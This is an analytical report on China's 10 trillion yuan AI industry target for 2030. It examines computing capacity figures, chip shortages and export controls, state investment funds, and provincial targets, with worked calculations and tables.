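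Cloud revenue has another weakness. Training models makes up more than 62 per cent of the business at the Wuxi centre, and the customers for training are mostly developers who hope to sell AI later. Their payments count as industry sales now, even if factories and households never buy enough AI to cover them. Yang expects AI's short-term contribution to economic growth to depend on investment in computing infrastructure. If so, the industry could keep pace with the target for a year or two while its final customers still spend very little, but its sales could fall as soon as investors lost patience.

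## Judging whether computing power and chips can be supplied

Every AI service runs on computing power, so a shortage would limit how much AI Chinese companies could sell. Chips, servers and rented computing time also count as sales themselves. In CAICT's count, they belong to the infrastructure layer, which made up 38 per cent of the core industry in 2025. A new data centre therefore adds to the industry's sales when its owner buys the equipment and again as customers pay to use it.

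### Sending work to idle machines

Most of China's computing facilities developed region by region, with different technical standards. Science and Technology Daily's *Progress in Integrated Computing Network Construction* (2026) calls the result "computing silos", and the government wants to connect them through a national integrated computing power network. The network builds on "East Data, West Computing", a programme begun in 2022 to move data centres from crowded eastern cities to western provinces with cheap renewable electricity. The network now has eight hubs and ten clusters of data centres, and its national platform for monitoring and allocating capacity covers about 70 per cent of the country's intelligent computing power (capacity suited to AI).

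In simple terms, a data centre reports its spare capacity to the platform, and a customer submits a job, such as analysing a hospital's archived scans. The platform finds a centre with suitable processors available, the data travel there over a fast link, and the results come back. A Guiyang newspaper's July feature describes a core site in Zhengzhou, in central China, where tens of thousands of Chinese accelerators (specialised AI processors) handle work from Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen. The NDRC also plans more direct lines between the hubs, according to GMT8 Press' *National Development and Reform Commission* (2026).

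A system that inspects parts on a fast production line needs its answer within milliseconds, so its computer has to be nearby. A large model can be trained anywhere, but the processors exchange data constantly and work best in one place, so twenty half-empty local data centres cannot replace one big cluster. Software written for one maker's chips may also need rewriting to run on another's. The network suits the possibly large number of medium-sized jobs that can tolerate a short delay.

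### How much capacity there is

At a press conference on 31 July 2026, the NDRC's spokesperson, Jiang Yi, said that intelligent computing power at the end of June was 2.8 times its level a year earlier. Jiang added that the first "supercluster" of 100,000 Chinese-made accelerator cards had gone into operation. The text of the remarks in Zhitongcaijing (2026), a Chinese financial news service, does not give the total amount of computing power.

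In January, MIIT put China's computing capacity in 2025 at 1,590 EFLOPS, China Daily reported. One EFLOPS is a billion billion operations per second. On 17 July, MIIT vice-minister Ke Jixin gave a figure of 2,185 EFLOPS, according to Zhitongcaijing. The NDRC has published one figure of its own, for the end of March. Zhang (2026), in *China to accelerate construction of computing power network*, reports it as 1.882 million PFLOPS (1,882 EFLOPS), 2.5 times the level a year before.

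The table lists these in order. MIIT's figures are assumed to describe the end of December and the end of June, and the two earliest amounts are calculated by dividing later ones by the NDRC's multiples.

| End of | EFLOPS | Basis |
|---|---:|---|
| March 2025 | about 753 | 1,882 ÷ 2.5 |
| June 2025 | about 780 | 2,185 ÷ 2.8 |
| December 2025 | 1,590 | MIIT |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | NDRC |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | MIIT |

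The two ministries' figures are consistent only if capacity doubled in the second half of 2025 after hardly growing in the spring. Several very large centres may have opened at about the same time. Officials may also have changed what they counted, or the numerical precision at which they rated the processors. Many accelerators can do about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and none of these announcements gives the precision.

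The jump also inflates the multiple of 2.8. China added 595 EFLOPS in the first half of 2026. If it adds the same amount in the second half, capacity will end the year at 2,780 EFLOPS, 1.75 times the level of December 2025. The multiple would then have fallen from 2.8 to 1.75 even though China added capacity as fast in the second half as in the first.

At that constant pace, capacity would reach about 7,500 EFLOPS at the end of 2030, or 4.7 times the 2025 level. This is between the growth in sales that the target requires on the broad count (2.1-fold) and on the narrow count (8.3-fold). But sales need not grow in step with capacity. CAICT's figure for infrastructure sales rose by 59 per cent in 2025, while capacity more than doubled between March and December.

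China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026) identifies the Dawning 8000, built by the computer maker Sugon, as the first Chinese-made 100,000-card supercluster. If each card provides 0.5 to 1 PFLOPS, the cluster would supply 50 to 100 EFLOPS, or 2 to 5 per cent of the national total. It is more important as evidence that Chinese processors can work together in the numbers needed to train the largest models.

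### What 4 trillion yuan of building adds

Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026) reports that Jiang also said the computing network should receive about 4 trillion yuan of new direct investment between 2026 and 2030, mostly from enterprises. Wallstreetcn's *Insights into China's AI Development from Three Consecutive NDRC Press Conferences* (2026) attributes the estimate to unnamed "relevant institutions". The figure is therefore a forecast of what companies will spend, not money already set aside.

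The sum is twice the figure reported seven weeks earlier. Bloomberg's *China preparing US$295 bil plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* described a draft state plan to spend 2 trillion yuan on data centres over five years, joining the country's scattered facilities into one network by 2028. Bloomberg's sources said this excluded spending by private firms such as Alibaba and Tencent, which could explain the difference. Trivium China's *China’s USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) traces the 2 trillion yuan to a government press conference in January 2025. If both accounts are right, the NDRC's number may be larger more because it counts private spending than because the government has become more ambitious.

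Spread evenly, 4 trillion yuan comes to 800 billion a year, or 8 per cent of the 10 trillion yuan target. Some of it will pay for land, buildings and cables, which are not AI products. Suppose that 70 per cent, or 560 billion yuan a year, goes on servers. In the earlier example of a chip sold four times, a server priced at 130,000 yuan contained a chip worth 100,000. At that ratio the servers would contain 431 billion yuan of chips. If Chinese firms made them all, a count that adds up every firm's sales would record both amounts:

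560 + 431 = 991 billion yuan a year

That is about 10 per cent of the target, not counting income from renting out the machines. The figure for 2030 could be higher, since companies may spend more towards the end of the period. If investment grew by 20 per cent a year and still totalled 4 trillion, about 1.1 trillion would be spent in 2030.

But much of this spending continues the data-centre building already under way in 2025, when CAICT's infrastructure layer earned about 480 billion yuan. Only spending above the 2025 level brings the industry closer to its target, and the NDRC did not say how much companies invested that year.

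Investment also has to be repeated every year just to keep sales level. A data centre finished in 2029 adds nothing to equipment sales in 2030, so someone has to build another one to replace those sales, or a bigger one to increase them. If all building stopped at the end of 2029, the industry would lose the 991 billion yuan in 2030 even though every machine was still running.

In practice, some buying would continue because processors become outdated. If servers last five years, replacing those bought under the plan would cost the same 560 billion yuan a year. To make replacement worthwhile, their owners would need to collect at least that much in rent, plus enough to cover electricity and staff. The whole application layer, as CAICT defines it, earned about 700 billion yuan in 2025, so companies that sell AI applications would need far more revenue before they could pay that much rent.

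The plan's four trillion yuan works out to about 118 billion US dollars a year, less than a sixth of the 760 billion that Trivium China expects the largest US cloud companies to invest in 2026 alone. Damien Ma, who directs the research centre Carnegie China, cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that the top US firms outspend the four largest Chinese ones by about eight to one on AI infrastructure. In *Are Data Centers the Solution to China’s Renewables Excess Capacity?* (2026), Ma suggests that one reason may be that China's state-backed data centres spare private companies some of the expense. Construction and labour also cost less in China, so the gap in computing power is probably smaller than the gap in spending.

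A shortage of electricity is unlikely to delay construction. Computing centres used almost as much power in 2025 as two Three Gorges dams generate in a year, according to Science and Technology Daily, but that is only around 2 per cent of national consumption. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments on the five-year plan, Jeremy Wallace of Johns Hopkins University puts new solar capacity at about 950 gigawatts over five years. Western provinces cannot use all of their solar capacity. Damien Ma notes that the new energy plan treats computing as a way to use this surplus and calls for data centres to connect directly to wind and solar farms.

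### The supply of chips in late 2026

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. It relaxed the rules for Nvidia's H200 after the two countries' presidents held a summit in 2025, and approved sales to ten Chinese companies. No Chinese chip yet matches the H200 for training models, although Nvidia has newer processors.

China then restricted the imports itself. In July, officials told companies that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in all, and should favour Chinese processors for inference (running finished models). AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reports that by early November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong without permission to enter the mainland. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

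An H200 performs about one PFLOPS at 16-bit precision, so the chips in Hong Kong total about 600 EFLOPS. If the official capacity figures use the same precision, that is as much as China added in the first half of 2026. A good part of the present shortage is therefore China's choice, and the government could ease it within weeks by approving the imports.

It could do so only once, however, because new supplies have stopped. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping them. Kress gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

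A day earlier, the US government had acted to restrict another source of computing power, the foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips they cannot buy. Under the new rule, centres that supply "significant volumes of computing power" to Chinese firms must obtain a US licence within 90 days or risk losing access to chips. Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil. AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports exemptions for US companies with data centres in those countries and for systems that online retailers and social media companies use.

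This rule could help or hinder China in reaching the 10 trillion yuan target. Rent that a Chinese developer pays to a data centre in Malaysia probably doesn't count towards China's industry total. If the developer moves the work to China, the rent becomes Chinese revenue. If it can't find spare processors there, it may train a smaller model or none.

Chinese chipmakers are selling everything they can make. Huawei had sold out of its Ascend 910C by August, yet Chinese chips still could not fully replace the H200, according to *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026). Huawei's next accelerator card, the 950DT, costs more than 250,000 yuan, 20 to 50 per cent above the company's quote two months earlier. *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (China Economic Review, 2026) attributes the increase to a lack of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory chips that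 feed data to an AI processor. Huawei's rival Cambricon raised the price of its next chip by 20 to 30 per cent for the same reason. Designing a better processor would not solve this problem, because it would need the memory too.

Prices and orders also show how far supply falls short. By late October, sellers on the mainland were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, roughly triple its cost in autumn 2025, according to AsiaOne. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 cards, a weaker Nvidia product that US rules allow, for over 35 billion dollars at list price. That is about 240 billion yuan, half of what the whole infrastructure layer, as CAICT defines it, earned in 2025. The three companies would be unlikely to place such an order if they could buy enough good Chinese chips.

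More Chinese supply is on the way. Nine types of Chinese AI chip passed a government security review in May, according to Bloomberg, which makes it possible to sell them in more sensitive sectors. The NDRC said in July that work would soon begin on a group of projects in chip design, equipment, manufacturing and packaging, some worth hundreds of billions of yuan. Chip factories take years to build and more time after that to run well, so these projects will probably add more to supply in 2029 and 2030 than in 2027.

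China's shortage is in the most advanced processors and memory, not in chips generally. Its exports of integrated circuits rose by 88.7 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to CCTV News' *MIIT Unveils Latest Developments in Computing Power* (2026). If AI-related industries were defined to include the whole chip trade, they could show rapid growth even while model developers waited months for accelerators.

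### Getting more out of existing hardware

Kendra Schaefer, a partner at Trivium China, argues in the DigiChina forum that the export controls have pushed planners towards making better use of existing hardware. The state can do little more to speed up chip manufacturing, which Schaefer calls an engineering problem, but it can decide where data centres go and who uses them. Schaefer finds this aim at three levels of the five-year plan: the national network, supervision of local governments, and a move by companies and public bodies to the public cloud.

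Schaefer describes local governments racing to build data centres to meet regional targets for digitalisation. Officials often ignored whether the local grid could power them, whether renewable energy was available, or whether anyone nearby needed the computing. The small centres stood half empty, and they also competed with the big cloud companies for scarce AI chips, which they used less well. The plan now calls for "orderly construction", which Schaefer reads as the central government taking back control over where capacity goes.

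Schaefer's figure for the waste comes from CAICT, which puts China's cloud utilisation rate at about 28 per cent, against roughly 60 per cent in the United States. Schaefer attributes the gap to state-owned firms and government agencies running their own machines, which suggests that the rate may measure how widely organisations use cloud services, not how busy the processors are. If so, catching up with the American rate would not necessarily double China's computing power, because the machines outside the cloud may already be busy.

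Cao Zhiguang, a vice-president of Sugon's subsidiary in Henan, said that moving jobs between centres and away from peak hours had raised the use of machines across the network from under 50 per cent to full load. Sugon sells computing equipment, and no large system runs at full load all the time, so the claim needs some discounting. Still, if better scheduling doubled the useful work of every AI processor in China, the gain would equal another 2,185 EFLOPS, which would take nearly two years to build at the pace of early 2026.

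The effect on the industry's sales is less obvious. Suppose that three state firms each buy a server for 130,000 yuan and use it 30 per cent of the time. They could instead share one server at a cloud company, which would charge them a total of 200,000 yuan in rent over its life. Sales, counting both the server and the rent, would fall from 390,000 yuan to 330,000, although the firms would do the same work. While chips are scarce, other customers would buy the two spare servers and total sales would rise. Once chips are plentiful, sharing servers would reduce total sales slightly, even though it would be good for the economy.

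Besides better use of old hardware, the plan calls for better high-end processors, very large computing clusters and government purchases of computing services. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute emphasizes these measures in the same forum. They would add to both capacity and sales, provided that the chips are available.

### Whether shortages lower the total or raise it

Chip shortages could put the 10 trillion yuan target out of reach, because AI companies cannot sell services without the machines to run them. But keeping foreign chips out of China also leaves more customers for Huawei and Cambricon, whose sales count as Chinese industry. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, expects the two companies to dominate the country's AI server market as Nvidia retreats.

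The earlier chain of four sales can show which effect is larger. The first column below assumes an imported chip, whose maker's revenue does not count as Chinese. The second assumes an equally good Chinese chip at the same price. The third assumes a Chinese chip that does half as much computing, so the cloud company and the application developer sell half as much.

| Sales in yuan | Imported chip | Equal Chinese chip | Chinese chip with half the output |
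|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Chip maker | 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Server maker | 130,000 | 130,000 | 130,000 |
| Cloud company | 200,000 | 200,000 | 100,000 |
| Application developer | 260,000 | 260,000 | 130,000 |
| Total | 590,000 | 690,000 | 460,000 |

Replacing the import with an equal Chinese chip raises the total by 17 per cent, and replacing it with the weaker one lowers it by 22 per cent. The two effects cancel out when the Chinese chip does about 78 per cent as much computing for the money:

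(590,000 − 230,000) ÷ 460,000 ≈ 0.78

In a shortage, the break-even point would be lower because customers pay more for each hour of computing. The comparison also assumes that the buyer can get the imported chip. A company that can't get it must choose between a Chinese chip and no chip, and even the weaker chip adds 460,000 yuan.

Replacing foreign chips with Chinese ones can add only a limited amount to the industry's sales. Suppose that Chinese firms' share of the 431 billion yuan of chips a year rose from an assumed half to 80 per cent, which Bloomberg reports is the aim of the draft state plan. Their sales would rise by about 130 billion yuan a year, or 1.3 per cent of the target, and most of that gain could not be repeated. On the narrow count, if applications kept their 55 per cent share of a 10 trillion yuan industry, a computing shortage that cut their sales by a tenth would cost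 550 billion yuan.

Over the whole period, the stronger view is that shortages will limit the core industry's growth. The shift to Chinese suppliers comes first and shows up quickly in chipmakers' accounts, so the figures for 2026 and 2027 may look healthy while developers are already turning customers away. Shortages are a much smaller danger on the broad count, because two-thirds of CCID's total for 2025 came from smart products. A phone, car or factory robot mostly runs on its own modest processor, which Chinese firms can make or still buy abroad.

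## Judging the financing and the local targets

Young AI companies usually spend more than they earn for years and need outside money until they have enough customers. In China, much of that money comes from national and local state investment funds. Local governments also set their own AI targets, but hardly any official has to meet a figure in yuan.

### From the central budget to a start-up

The NDRC and the finance ministry launched the national venture capital guidance fund in December 2025. It invests mostly in other funds. Xinhua's *China unveils national venture capital guidance fund to boost innovation* (2025) describes its three tiers. A national company holds the central government's money and invests it in three regional funds, which cover the Beijing area, the Yangtze River Delta around Shanghai, and the Greater Bay Area of Guangdong, Hong Kong and Macao. The regional funds buy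 stakes in smaller sub-funds and directly in some companies. Professional managers run the sub-funds, look for other investors and pick the start-ups. At least 70 per cent of the capital must go to early-stage firms. The fund will run for 20 years, so its managers can wait a long time for a return.

*State VC fund primed to back future sectors* (Ouyang, 2025) reports that the central government supplies 100 billion yuan and that the three regional funds total more than 50 billion yuan. *Venture capital guidance funds projected to empower tech innovation firms* (China Daily, 2025) gives more than 50 billion yuan for each regional fund. The higher figure is more plausible, because three funds meant to attract other investors are unlikely to end up with only half as much as the central government supplies.

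Officials expect the guidance fund to have more than 600 sub-funds and have capped their average size at 1 billion yuan, so 600 of them could hold at most 600 billion. But in February 2026 Pan Xiaodong, a science ministry official, gave the fund an "estimated total scale" of 1 trillion yuan (Xinhua, *China ramps up financial support for tech innovation*, 2026). Reaching that figure would take at least 1,000 sub-funds, or hundreds of billions of yuan from other investors in the same start-ups.

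Local governments and private investors would supply the fund's 1 trillion yuan over 20 years, according to the International Federation of Robotics press release *China to Invest 1 Trillion Yuan in Robotics and High-Tech Industries* (2025). That averages 50 billion yuan a year for every field the fund covers, including biomedicine, quantum technology and aerospace. If a fifth went to AI start-ups, they would receive 10 billion yuan a year, or 0.1 per cent of the 10 trillion yuan target. A successful start-up can eventually sell far more than it received from investors, but most firms at this stage will still be small in 2030.

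### Buying out the early investors

Venture investors make most of their money by selling their shares. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai boosts M&A funds to spur innovation* (2026) explains that many Chinese funds from the investment boom of 2015 and 2016 will soon need to sell. They often want to sell on a stock exchange, but many start-ups never become large or profitable enough to list. The funds may instead be able to sell to a merger fund, which usually takes control of a company, combines it with others and sells the larger business later.

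Suppose a venture fund paid 20 million yuan in 2016 for a fifth of a company that makes inspection cameras. The company now earns modest profits but cannot list on a stock exchange. A merger fund buys all of it for 300 million yuan. The venture fund receives 60 million yuan and returns it to its investors, who can then back new start-ups. The merger fund combines the camera maker with a developer of inspection software and later sells both to a large manufacturer.

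The 300 million yuan adds nothing to AI sales because it pays for shares, not products. The purchase helps China reach its 10 trillion yuan target only indirectly, by freeing money for new firms and perhaps by strengthening the combined business.

The NDRC was still studying a national merger fund in January 2026, according to Xinhua's *China to study establishment of national-level M&A fund* (2026). On 6 March Zheng said that the government would establish the fund that year. Five days later *China* (2026), an entry in Global Trade Alert's database of trade and industrial policies, still listed it as a proposal with no starting date. The fund does not seem to have opened by early December. The provinces have moved faster. Guizhou registered a merger fund of 2 billion yuan in August, and Henan registered one of 15 billion in November. Jiangsu's fund of 7 billion yuan appeared in company records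 in December, according to 第一财经's *江苏省产业并购基金登记成立 出资额70亿* (2026).

Xinhua's *China to set up national M&A fund to support venture capital investment* (2026) applies Zheng's forecast of more than 1 trillion yuan to the merger fund alone. In the longer text from GMT8 Press, Zheng mentions the guidance fund and the merger fund in one sentence and then says that "this effort" will draw in over 1 trillion, which could refer to both funds. Pan had given the same amount for the guidance fund a week earlier, so adding the two forecasts to get 2 trillion yuan may count the same money twice.

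Merger funds also carry a risk for investors. Tian and Wang (2026), in *并购基金的双重属性与规范发展*, compared listed Chinese companies before and after they set up merger funds with companies that had not done so, and found that those with funds became more prone to sudden share-price falls. Tian and Wang attribute this partly to complicated deals that let managers delay reporting losses and make it harder for auditors to trace the money. The effect was stronger when the funds invested outside the state's list of strategic emerging industries, so AI deals may be less exposed to it.

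### Promises, payments and purchases

Headlines about these funds usually give the committed amount, which is what investors have promised to pay in. The fund receives the money only when investors pay it, and spends it only when it buys a stake in a company. The company may then hold the cash for a year before it orders a server, and only that order counts as an AI sale.

Henan's merger fund has a headline size of 15 billion yuan, but *150亿元河南省并购母基金落地* (曾 and 丁, 2026) puts the first instalment at 3 billion. The fund has ten years to invest, then five to sell its investments. The table compares it with three other local funds that cover AI. The details of the Shenzhen and Shanghai chip funds come from a July 2026 round-up in National Business Daily, and those of the Pudong fund from Shanghai Municipal Government's *Pudong to add 1,000 AI firms in next three years* (2025).

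| Fund | Headline size (billion yuan) | First instalment (billion yuan) | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Henan merger fund | 15 | 3 | 20% |
| Shenzhen industrial fund | 10 | 3.94 | 39% |
| Pudong AI seed fund | 2 | 0.5 | 25% |
| Shanghai AI chip fund | 1.5 | 1 | 67% |
| Total | 28.5 | 8.44 | 30% |

The national guidance fund has progressed in a similar way. At the launch in December, its regional funds signed letters of intent with 49 sub-funds and 27 companies. GMT8 Press' *Deepening the linkage of national-level funds, Tianjin landed the first batch* (2026) reports that by mid-March the Beijing area's fund had signed contracts with four sub-funds and one company and made its first payment. These few contracts are still far short of a trillion yuan.

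The tiers also overlap, so adding up their sizes can count the same money more than once. If the central company has 100 billion yuan, the regional funds 150 billion and the sub-funds 600 billion, the sizes add up to 850 billion. But if all the money in the upper tiers passes down to the sub-funds, the total is only 600 billion.

Officials also credit their own money with bringing in other investors' money. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai boosts key industries with new fund investments* (2026) reports that three city funds plan to put 4.71 billion yuan into 17 sub-funds with a combined size of 22.89 billion, or nearly five yuan in total for each yuan from the city. Some of the other investors might have backed the same companies anyway, and some are probably state bodies too. 冯's *150亿，投资人奔赴河南募资* (2026) reports that the full 15 billion yuan for a fund in Henan was promised by provincial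 investment companies, state-owned industrial groups, and investors controlled by the city of Zhengzhou or its Zhengdong district. One investor is publicly traded, but Zhengzhou controls it. The plan is to attract banks and insurers at the next level down, but for now the fund combines money from different parts of the same provincial state sector.

### The AI fund, the banks and the stock market

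The national AI industry investment fund is more closely tied to the target. It was set up in January 2025 and has 60.06 billion yuan in capital, according to Huanqiu, a Chinese news site. Its investors are a Shanghai fund manager and the third phase of the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, the state chip fund known as the "Big Fund". Adding the AI fund's capital to the Big Fund's would therefore count some money twice.

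Benzinga reported that the AI fund covers computing power, data, algorithms, applications and robots. In early 2026 the fund bought into a young chip designer, whose registered capital rose from about 18.7 million yuan to 19.2 million, according to GMT8 Press' *National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund invests in chip research and development* (2026). If the fund received all the new shares and no others, it owns 2.5 per cent of the company. The price it paid is unknown but was probably much higher than the increase in registered capital. If the fund invested all its money over five years, it would spend 12 billion yuan a year, about 2.5 per cent of what the infrastructure layer, as CAICT defines it, earned in 2025.

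Banks lend much more than these funds invest. Pan said that outstanding loans to small and medium-sized technology firms reached 3.63 trillion yuan at the end of 2025, up 19.8 per cent. The increase over the year was therefore:

3.63 − (3.63 ÷ 1.198) ≈ 0.6 trillion yuan

That is ten times the size of the national AI fund, but the loans went to technology firms of every kind. The central bank encourages this lending by offering commercial banks up to 1.2 trillion yuan at 1.25 per cent interest for loans that support innovation and new equipment. Banks and companies also issued 1.8 trillion yuan of "technology innovation bonds" in 2025. These totals also overlap, because a bank can sell a bond and lend the proceeds to a technology firm.

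Loans suit a company that owns a data centre or a packaging plant, because it has regular income and assets the bank can seize if it defaults. A model developer may own little except code. Chongqing's municipal government suggests special loans for computing power in its AI plan, and wants lenders to accept algorithms, intellectual property and rights to use data as collateral. Lending against these assets would help small developers, but a bank might struggle to sell a failed company's two-year-old model for close to the value of the loan. In Shanghai, China Construction Bank limits this risk by having professional investors choose the borrowers. It offers loans to companies after a state investment group has bought a stake in them, according to the city's state-assets commission.

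Companies can also raise money that they do not have to repay by selling new shares to the public. Moore Threads and MetaX, which design AI processors, listed in Shanghai in December 2025. The model developers Zhipu and MiniMax followed in Hong Kong in January 2026. TrendForce's *China's Big Fund Phase III Pivot* (2026) reported in August that the memory makers CXMT and YMTC were raising money from investors too. Their fundraising may matter more for the target than another model company's listing, because a shortage of memory is holding back Chinese AI chips. TrendForce also reported that the Big Fund had shifted from building chip factories towards packaging, equipment and computing chips.

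AI shares led the mainland stock market in the first half of 2026, according to China Information News, the statistics bureau's newspaper, which denied that the rise was mere hype. Higher share prices let the next company to list raise more by selling the same number of shares, though they put no money into companies that have already listed. Because the amount raised depends on share prices, the stock market is the least predictable source of finance here. If prices fell sharply in 2027, developers that expected to list in 2028 would have to find state investors or cut their orders for computing power.

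A lack of finance looks like a smaller danger to the target than a lack of paying customers or advanced chips. The state can keep lending and investing for years, but it cannot use loans and investment to make factories and households buy AI.

### What local governments have promised

The NDRC does not seem to have divided the 10 trillion yuan among the provinces. Local governments write their own plans and copy some national goals. Beijing and Chongqing both repeat the State Council's aim of more than 90 per cent adoption of smart devices and AI agents by 2030. Each government decides whether to add a figure in yuan. Beijing's industrial plan for 2026 to 2030 has no such figure for AI output, although the city has a target for 2026 alone.

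The table shows the targets of four places. Beijing's target comes from *Beijing Strives to Grow AI Industry Scale to over 550 Billion Yuan* (Beijing Municipal Government, 2026). The growth rates are valid only if each place's starting figure and target cover the same industry, which is doubtful for Beijing and Zhejiang because their starting figures are for "core" AI.

| Place | Target (yuan) | Deadline | What it covers | Starting figure (yuan) | Growth a year |
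|---|---:|---:|---|---:|---:|
| Beijing | over 550 billion | 2026 | AI industry, undefined | about 450 billion, 2025 | 22% |
| Pudong, Shanghai | over 200 billion | 2028 | core AI industry | over 160 billion, mid-2025 | 8% |
| Zhejiang | 1.2 trillion | 2030 | AI industry | 713 billion, 2025 | 11% |
| Chongqing | over 250 billion | 2030 | smart-economy core industries | none | unknown |

The four targets add up to 2.2 trillion yuan, 22 per cent of the national target, but the sum has little meaning because it combines targets for three different years that use at least two definitions. It also leaves out Guangdong and most of Shanghai.

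Adjusting for these problems does not produce a better total. If Beijing's AI industry kept growing by 22 per cent a year, it would reach about 1.2 trillion yuan in 2030. That would raise the sum by some 670 billion, but the assumed growth rate is based on one year's target. Pudong's government says the district has about 40 per cent of Shanghai's AI industry, so its target implies 500 billion yuan for the whole city in 2028, which is less than the more than 550 billion Shanghai already reported for 2025.

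The growth rates are more useful than the sum, because a place that defines AI broadly may use the same definition for both its starting figure and its target. Pudong and Zhejiang plan for slower growth than the 16 per cent a year that the national target requires on the broad count, and no place in the table plans for anything close to the more than 50 per cent required on the narrow count. Local officials often choose targets they expect to beat, and Pudong set its target before the State Council launched AI Plus. Even so, these governments are not preparing for the eightfold growth that the narrow count requires.

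Chongqing's 2030 target became five times as large when the city changed the label, but the new target may be easier to meet. An earlier draft of the city's plan put the core AI industry at 21.1 billion yuan in 2025 and aimed for 50 billion in 2030, which meant growth of 19 per cent a year. The final plan, from July 2026, instead set a target of 250 billion yuan for the "smart-economy core industries". According to the draft, the city's core and related AI industries together had already passed 200 billion yuan. If the new label covers roughly the same businesses, they need to grow by less than 5 per cent a year. The number of AI companies given for 2025 also changed between the two versions, from 89 to 392.

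Chongqing's 250 billion yuan target is not binding. The plan marks it as an "expected" indicator, and a note describes all the indicators as guidance and policy reference. The only two binding indicators concern safety. At most 5 per cent of training data may contain illegal information, and at least 90 per cent of what models generate must pass inspection. The draft had a third, requiring Chinese products to replace at least 60 per cent of foreign core AI hardware and software, but the final plan dropped it.

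### Where the growth would have to come from

Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong, Zhejiang and Shandong account for more than 80 per cent of China's AI industry as measured by CAICT, China Daily reported. That is just over 1 trillion yuan of the 2025 total of about 1.27 trillion, which leaves about 250 billion for the other 26 provincial-level regions of mainland China, or less than 10 billion each on average.

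The narrow count therefore depends heavily on the five leaders. If they kept growing by 40 per cent a year, they would reach about 5.5 trillion yuan in 2030. The other regions would have to grow by about 78 per cent a year to supply the remaining 4.5 trillion. Some of them have cheap electricity for data centres, but few have many AI developers or chip designers.

Inland regions can contribute much more to the target if the NDRC uses the broad count, which includes devices. Chongqing's draft reports an output of 10.6 million AI computers. At an assumed price of 4,000 yuan each, they would be worth about 42 billion yuan, about twice the city's core AI industry. The city's smart electric-car industry has an annual output of more than 800 billion yuan. Officials in a province with assembly plants and few software firms therefore have a good reason to prefer the smart-economy label.

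### Copying and competition

Local funds tend to choose the same fields. National Business Daily's round-up for one week in July 2026 included new funds in Shenzhen, Shanghai, Kunming and a district of Chongqing, all with AI among their priorities. Henan, a province better known for farming, lists 78 priorities for government funds, including humanoid robots and general-purpose large models. Local funds often expect a company to open an office or factory locally in return for investment, so a start-up can end up with branches it does not need in several cities.

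China's leaders know about the duplication. In July 2025 President Xi Jinping asked officials whether every province really had to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles. That November an NDRC spokesperson, Li Chao, warned of a possible bubble in humanoid robots, because more than 150 companies were making them and many of the products were very similar. Dagong, a Chinese credit-rating agency, says three sets of rules introduced since January 2025 should correct old faults in government funds: scattered investment, copycat competition, weak risk control, and more attention to size than to results. The national guidance fund does not require companies to invest in any particular place, which removes one cause of duplication.

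Local rules have limits, however. Shanghai's Huangpu district now forbids a second guidance fund for the same field and stage of investment, but other districts can still set up their own. Some well-meant rules may even encourage funds to copy each other. 福建省财政厅's *关于省十四届人大四次会议第20261635号建议的答复* (2026), a reply from Fujian's finance department to a provincial legislator, explains that fund managers can avoid blame for an honest loss if they invested in a national fund or followed one into a project. This protects managers who take risks, but it gives the most protection to those who make the same investments as everyone else.

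The case for letting local governments compete rests largely on electric cars. Many local governments backed their own manufacturers and lost a lot of the money. But in 2020 investors led by the city of Hefei put 7 billion yuan into NIO, a carmaker that was running out of cash, and it survived. Competition among many carmakers also created a large supply of batteries, motors and engineers that the surviving companies could draw on. A central planner choosing three companies in advance might well have chosen the wrong ones.

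The comparison with cars works best for robots and AI devices, which also need many suppliers. A small factory can test a design for one without spending billions. The comparison works less well for large models and advanced chips, where developers need scarce processors or memory in one place. If ten provinces each back a model company with a tenth of the computing power it needs, they may get no good model. China would probably do best to let cities compete over products while it concentrates its scarcest hardware in a few companies.

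A sales target does little to discourage duplication in the short term. If ten cities each build a robot factory, they buy ten sets of equipment, and suppliers record every sale even if only three factories survive. Duplication later pushes prices down. If factories sell three times as many robots at a third of the price, customers benefit, but the industry's revenue stays the same.

Inflated reporting is harder to judge, because an honest official can raise a total by choosing a wider definition. Provincial GDP figures used to add up to more than the national total, until the statistics bureau took over the calculation in 2019. The AI figures for Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang alone exceed CAICT's national count by about a third, and no national office checks them against one another. If the NDRC built its 2030 total by adding up what the provinces reported, that total could pass 10 trillion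 yuan partly because the provinces' claims overlap.

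## Following progress to 2030

The NDRC has not published yearly goals for reaching 10 trillion yuan. The table shows the yearly totals needed to reach the target by 2030, assuming steady growth from each of the two best documented totals for 2025, CAICT's for the core AI industry and CCID's for the smart economy. All amounts are in trillions of yuan.

| Year | Narrow count, growing 53% a year | Broad count, growing 16% a year |
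|---|---:|---:|
| 2025 | 1.2 | 4.77 |
| 2026 | 1.8 | 5.5 |
| 2027 | 2.8 | 6.4 |
| 2028 | 4.3 | 7.4 |
| 2029 | 6.5 | 8.6 |
| 2030 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

On the narrow count, 39 per cent of the five-year increase comes in 2030, compared with 26 per cent on the broad count. Officials using the narrow count could therefore argue in 2028 that the industry would catch up, even if it was far behind.

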